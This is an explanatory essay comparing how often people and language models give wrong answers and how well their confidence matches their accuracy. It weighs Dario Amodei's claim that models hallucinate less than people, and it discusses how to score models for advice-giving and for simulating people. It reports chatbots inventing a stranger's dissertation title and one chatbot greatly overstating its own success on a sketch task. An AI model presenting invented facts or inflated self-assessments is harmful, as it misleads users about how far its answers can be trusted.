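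The hallucination rate is still a poor measure of caution by itself, because it leaves out every right answer. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions, each with 90% confidence, and declines the other ten. If it gets 81 right and nine wrong, its calibration is perfect. But its hallucination rate is 47%, because it gave wrong answers to nine of the 19 questions it did not get right. A high rate can mean that a model guesses recklessly or that it is well informed and had few occasions to abstain.

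### Whether people or models know better when they are right

Calibration allows a more direct comparison, though researchers have to decide which kind of confidence to measure in a model. They can read the probability it assigns to its answer, ask it to state a percentage, or judge how sure its wording sounds.

A model's probabilities can be fairly accurate while its wording is misleading. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The answers came from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 for multiple-choice questions and from a version of GPT-4o for trivia. People generally overestimated how reliable the answers were. They also trusted longer explanations more, even when the answers were no more accurate.

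When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of each answer to the probability the model assigned it, so that a doubtful answer began with an expression of doubt, people were better at judging whether the answers were correct. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that their usual replies did not convey. A model's confident mistake does more harm than a person's unsure guess if the listener can't tell that the model's answer is also a guess.

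*Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared stated confidence more directly by giving people and several chatbots the same tasks, including trivia and recognising sketches. Both tended to be overconfident, and the chatbots' confidence was about as accurate as the people's. But people who did badly usually lowered their estimates afterwards, while some chatbots didn't. Gemini recognised fewer than one of 20 sketches on average, then estimated that it had recognised about 14.

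Those chatbots are old now. Kelly and colleagues found that newer models differ a good deal by developer in how often they sound unsure. People also vary, from overconfident quiz-takers to the underconfident trainee anaesthetists. Neither people nor models have a single level of calibration across all questions.

### Amodei's claim that models hallucinate less than people

In May 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he suspected that AI models hallucinate less often than people, though in more surprising ways. He rightly added that it depends on how you measure it.

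One measure is the hallucination rate, which for people is 30 to 36% in the general-knowledge norms. Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon are well below that range, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are well above it. By this measure, the claim that models hallucinate less than people is true of some current models and false of others, including one of Anthropic's own.

Another measure is the number of wrong answers per 100 questions. People gave 20 to 23 in the norms, Fable 5.1 gave about 22 and Carbon about five. But the people answered general-knowledge questions, while the models answered specialised ones that most people would find much harder. On the same general-knowledge quiz, the models would probably make far fewer mistakes than people because they know far more of the answers.

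Comparing scores from tests with different questions can lead to absurd conclusions. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* describes the first version of the Artificial Analysis test, on which only four of 40 models had a net score above zero. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score, 13. The German students would have scored 14 on their own list, and the older Americans 13. These scores don't show that Gemini 3 Pro knew about as much as a German student, or that most models of the time were less reliable than one.

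A proper test would measure a group of people and several models on the same open-ended questions, let both say "I don't know", and tell both the penalty for a wrong answer. Until someone runs such a test, Amodei's claim is plausible for common knowledge and the best models, but unproven in general.

The second half of his claim has better support. When models miss a question that has a tempting wrong answer, they often choose the same one people do, as expected. Their errors are surprising when they answer questions to which a person would have no answer. Few people would invent a title for a stranger's dissertation, but Kalai and colleagues report that three popular chatbots each did so when asked about Kalai's.

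### What to score for each purpose

When a model gives advice, its score should depend on whether its answers are true and how much a wrong one would harm the user. Human error matters here only when someone is choosing between the model and a person. The model should then be compared with the person who would otherwise answer, under the conditions in which they would work. A hospital considering a model for questions about drug doses should compare it with its pharmacists, who can look things up, and not with the average visitor. If the model and the pharmacist make the same mistake, the hospital has a reason not to prefer the pharmacist on that question, but the dose is still wrong.

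Simulated people should reproduce the errors and ignorance of real people. If a researcher tries out a quiz on them that asks for the capital of Australia, they should answer "Sydney" or "no idea" about as often as real people do, and the right answer should come from those who would know it. The score should compare the share of each answer, question by question, with the shares measured in a sample of the group being simulated.

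A high score for one purpose is therefore no evidence of success at the other. A model whose simulated pupils score 97% might be an excellent tutor, but it is useless for finding out which questions are too hard for a class. A model that reproduced pupils' mistakes perfectly would be useful to the researcher, but it would teach those mistakes to anyone who used it as a tutor.
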